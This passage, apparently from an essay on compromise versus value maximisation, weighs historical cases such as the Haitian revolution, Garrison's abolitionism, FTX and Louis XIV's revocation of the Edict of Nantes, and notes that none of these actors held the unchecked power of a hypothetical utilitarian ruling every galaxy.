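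Other examples could be used to argue against compromise, however. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolution that ended slavery there without a bargain with their owners, although France later forced Haiti to pay compensation. Slavery in the United States ended through a civil war. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who refused all compromise and called the constitutional settlement "a covenant with death", now looks wiser than many of the moderates. FTX is also a hand-picked case. If its gambles had succeeded, few people would cite Bankman-Fried as a warning about maximisation.

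A more basic limit is that hardly anyone in these cases had the power to impose their aims. The abolitionists needed votes in Parliament, Conservation International could not seize the Amazon, and Bankman-Fried had a great deal of money but did not control the world. Louis XIV came closest, because French Protestants could no longer defend themselves by 1685, when he revoked an edict that his grandfather had declared perpetual. He still lost many skilled workers to rival countries, whereas a utilitarian who controlled every galaxy would have no rivals to lose people to.
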